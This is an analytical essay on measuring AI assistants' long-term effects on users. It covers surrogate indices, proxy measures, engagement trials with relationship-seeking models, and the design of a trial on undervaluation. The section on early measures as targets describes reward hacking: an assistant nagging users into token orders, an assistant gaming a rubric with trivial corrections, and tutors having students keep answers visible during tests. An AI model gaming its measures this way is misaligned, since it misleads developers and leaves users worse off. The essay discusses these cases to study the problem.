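### Predicting a long-term effect from early results

Economists have the same problem when they want to know how a job-training programme affects people's earnings years later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a single prediction of the late one. A developer could apply their method in three steps:

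1. Take past users whose early results and later outcome are both on record, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early results.
2. Randomly assign new users to two versions of the assistant and record only their early results.
3. Use the formula to predict each new user's outcome, then compare the average prediction for the two versions.

The formula is the surrogate index:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

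Y is the later outcome, S is the set of early results, and X is what the developer knew about the user beforehand. E[Y | S, X] is the average value of Y among users with the same S and X.

Suppose past users who tested a small batch in their first month had $34,000 of their savings left after a year, and those who ran no test had $18,000. If the frank reply raises the share who run a test from 20% to 50%, the index predicts an average gain of 0.3 × $16,000, or $4,800. The developer can make this estimate after one month instead of waiting a year.

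In a job-training experiment in California, Athey and colleagues showed that employment in the first six quarters could substitute for nine years of results. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, was also 35% smaller than with the nine-year results. Getting the same reduction from a larger sample would take about 2.4 times as many people.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method:

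- Assignment to the two versions is as good as random.
- Once the developer knows S and X, knowing which version a person used adds nothing to the prediction of Y.
- People with the same S and X have the same average outcome in the old data and the new experiment.

Random assignment satisfies only the first assumption. The second fails if the frank reply also stops some users from signing a lease, which saves them money that the index does not count. A hidden common cause can also bias the formula's estimate. Careful people may be more likely both to test a product and to protect their savings in other ways. If carefulness explains half of the $16,000 difference, the real gain is $2,400, not $4,800. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case called the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the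 early result but worsens the later one.

Experience at online companies suggests that such reversals are uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually point in the same direction. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) analysed 200 experiments at Netflix and found that the index and the two-month result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure makes the index look more reliable than it is, because most of the experiments found no significant effect. Of the changes that the index would have led Netflix to launch, 79% had a significant benefit at two months, and the index identified 65% of all the changes that had such a benefit.

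The exceptions are more worrying for AI assistants, because the workshop's experts saw more reversals when a company changed the quality of its content. For example, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook showed people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. Flattery may, like clickbait, increase activity at first and reduce it later, though no experiment on it has run for two years. These companies were also predicting activity and revenue, which can rise while users become worse off.

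### When the early measure becomes the target

Using an index to read the results of an experiment is safer than training an assistant to raise it. Suppose the developer rewards the assistant whenever a user orders a test batch. The assistant may learn to nag people into token orders, including people who would do better to drop the idea. If the share of users who order one rises from 20% to 90%, the index predicts a gain of $11,200 per user, but users' savings may hardly change. The third assumption no longer holds, because a test batch is no longer a reliable sign that someone is checking demand. An assistant could game a written rubric in a similar way, for example by correcting a trivial detail to pass the check for deference.

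Optimising an index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a company deciding which customers to target in order to increase its revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates that used the actual 18-month revenue. A policy that directly maximised revenue in the first few months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. But a policy that only chooses which customers to target has few ways to game an index. An assistant has more, because it can write anything. For example, some of the tutors that Macina and colleagues trained had students repeat the answer so that it would still be visible during the test.

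A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some measures out of training and by repeating the long experiment afterwards. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment for building or checking an index.

### Two trials that followed people for weeks

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows why whether people follow advice, an obvious early measure, can mislead. Two to three weeks after discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o, people who said they had followed its advice had improved more in well-being than those who had not, by 0.11 points on a combined score. In the control group, who had talked about hobbies, the gap was 0.17 points. A developer therefore could not safely conclude from the first gap that getting more people to follow advice would make them happier. The researchers suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives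 may both follow advice and feel better anyway.

Following advice may still help people, even though there was no overall gain in well-being. About 76% of people followed advice after a personal conversation, compared with 60% after one about hobbies. Even if following advice really raised a person's well-being by 0.11 points, having 16 more people in every 100 follow it would raise the average by less than 0.02 points, which is too little for a trial of 2,302 people to detect. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they had followed made them feel better.

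A single conversation can't show how approval changes with use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions and talked about itself as a new friend might, while the most relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

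After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of those versions and warmed to the others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

This is the best evidence so far that people can come to like an assistant that at first appealed to them less. It is not quite evidence of undervaluation in the sense used here, because each person rated only one version and was reacting to familiarity rather than to learning what the assistant had done for them. The groups' emotional and social health also did not differ detectably after the month, so the formal versions became more appealing without bringing a measurable benefit. The pattern may not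 extend to flattery, since approval of the sycophantic AI lasted through the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

The choice of topic did produce a small conflict between approval and outcome. People who discussed personal matters liked their first conversation 3.9 points more than people who discussed politics, but a month later their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of the politics group. Comparisons with a separate group that had only one conversation suggest that the political conversations helped and the personal ones had no effect. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers did not assign people to that group at random.

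People's wish to return was a poor guide to how much they enjoyed the conversations. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI made people sadder when conversations ended, and this effect grew over the month even as the conversations became less appealing. About 23% of all participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. A developer who treated return visits as a sign of later endorsement would have counted these people as satisfied.

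### A test of undervaluation

Neither trial both compared a response whose benefits come later with a suitable alternative and recorded all three of immediate approval, later endorsement and a measured outcome. A trial that did could directly test whether single-turn preference comparisons undervalue such responses.

To test honest disagreement, the researchers would recruit people about to make a decision, such as whether to open a small shop, and randomly assign them a frank or an encouraging assistant. Both assistants should be equally warm and say nothing false, so that the main difference is whether they point out the plan's weaknesses. Independent readers would check this before the trial. Participants would rate the advice immediately and again after six months, when the researchers would also examine their financial accounts. A third group with a neutral assistant would help separate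 the benefit of frankness from the harm of flattery.

The other behaviours need different outcome measures. Learners who receive either hints or full answers could take a transfer test several weeks later. Refusals are harder to study, because no ethical trial could give people a dangerous schedule for stopping their medicine. Researchers could compare a bare refusal with one that explains the danger and suggests a safer route, then ask whether people looked for the schedule elsewhere. However, this would test the explanation and suggestion, not the refusal itself.

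The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With d = 0.2, n is 392. If 30% of people drop out, each group must start with 560. Dropout was only about 5% in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues and 11% in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, but a six-month trial would probably lose more.

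A difference of 0.2 is small. A random person from the better group would score higher than a random person from the other about 56% of the time. Testing whether the gap in ratings changes by that much can take more people, depending on how closely each person's first and second ratings correlate. If the correlation is 0.5, 392 per group is still enough, but if it is 0.3, the trial needs about 549 per group before allowing for dropout.

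The results would have to be read together. The table gives the position of the frank group relative to the encouraged group.

| Immediate rating | Later rating | Outcome | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Equal or higher | Better | Clear sign of undervaluation |
| Lower | Still lower | Better | Users may not have noticed the benefit, or may value encouragement more |
| Lower | Still lower | No better | The low rating was probably fair |
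| Lower | Equal or higher | No better | Users changed their minds, but without a measured benefit |
| Equal or higher | Equal or higher | Better | Frankness helped, and ratings did not penalise it |

The second pattern is ambiguous because a user sees only their own result. To resolve this, the researchers could recruit new raters and show all of them both replies, but show only half of them the average results of the two groups. If 30% choose the frank reply without seeing the results and 45% choose it after seeing them, the raters who didn't see the results undervalued it. Detecting a shift of that size takes about 163 raters in each half. This test comes closest to the definition of undervaluation, because both halves make the same comparison but only one knows the consequences.

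One trial would answer the question for one kind of advice. A developer would need many trials to check whether replies that score better on an easy-to-collect measure, such as a rubric, also lead to better outcomes. Twenty trials, each with two groups of 560, would take 22,400 people. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.
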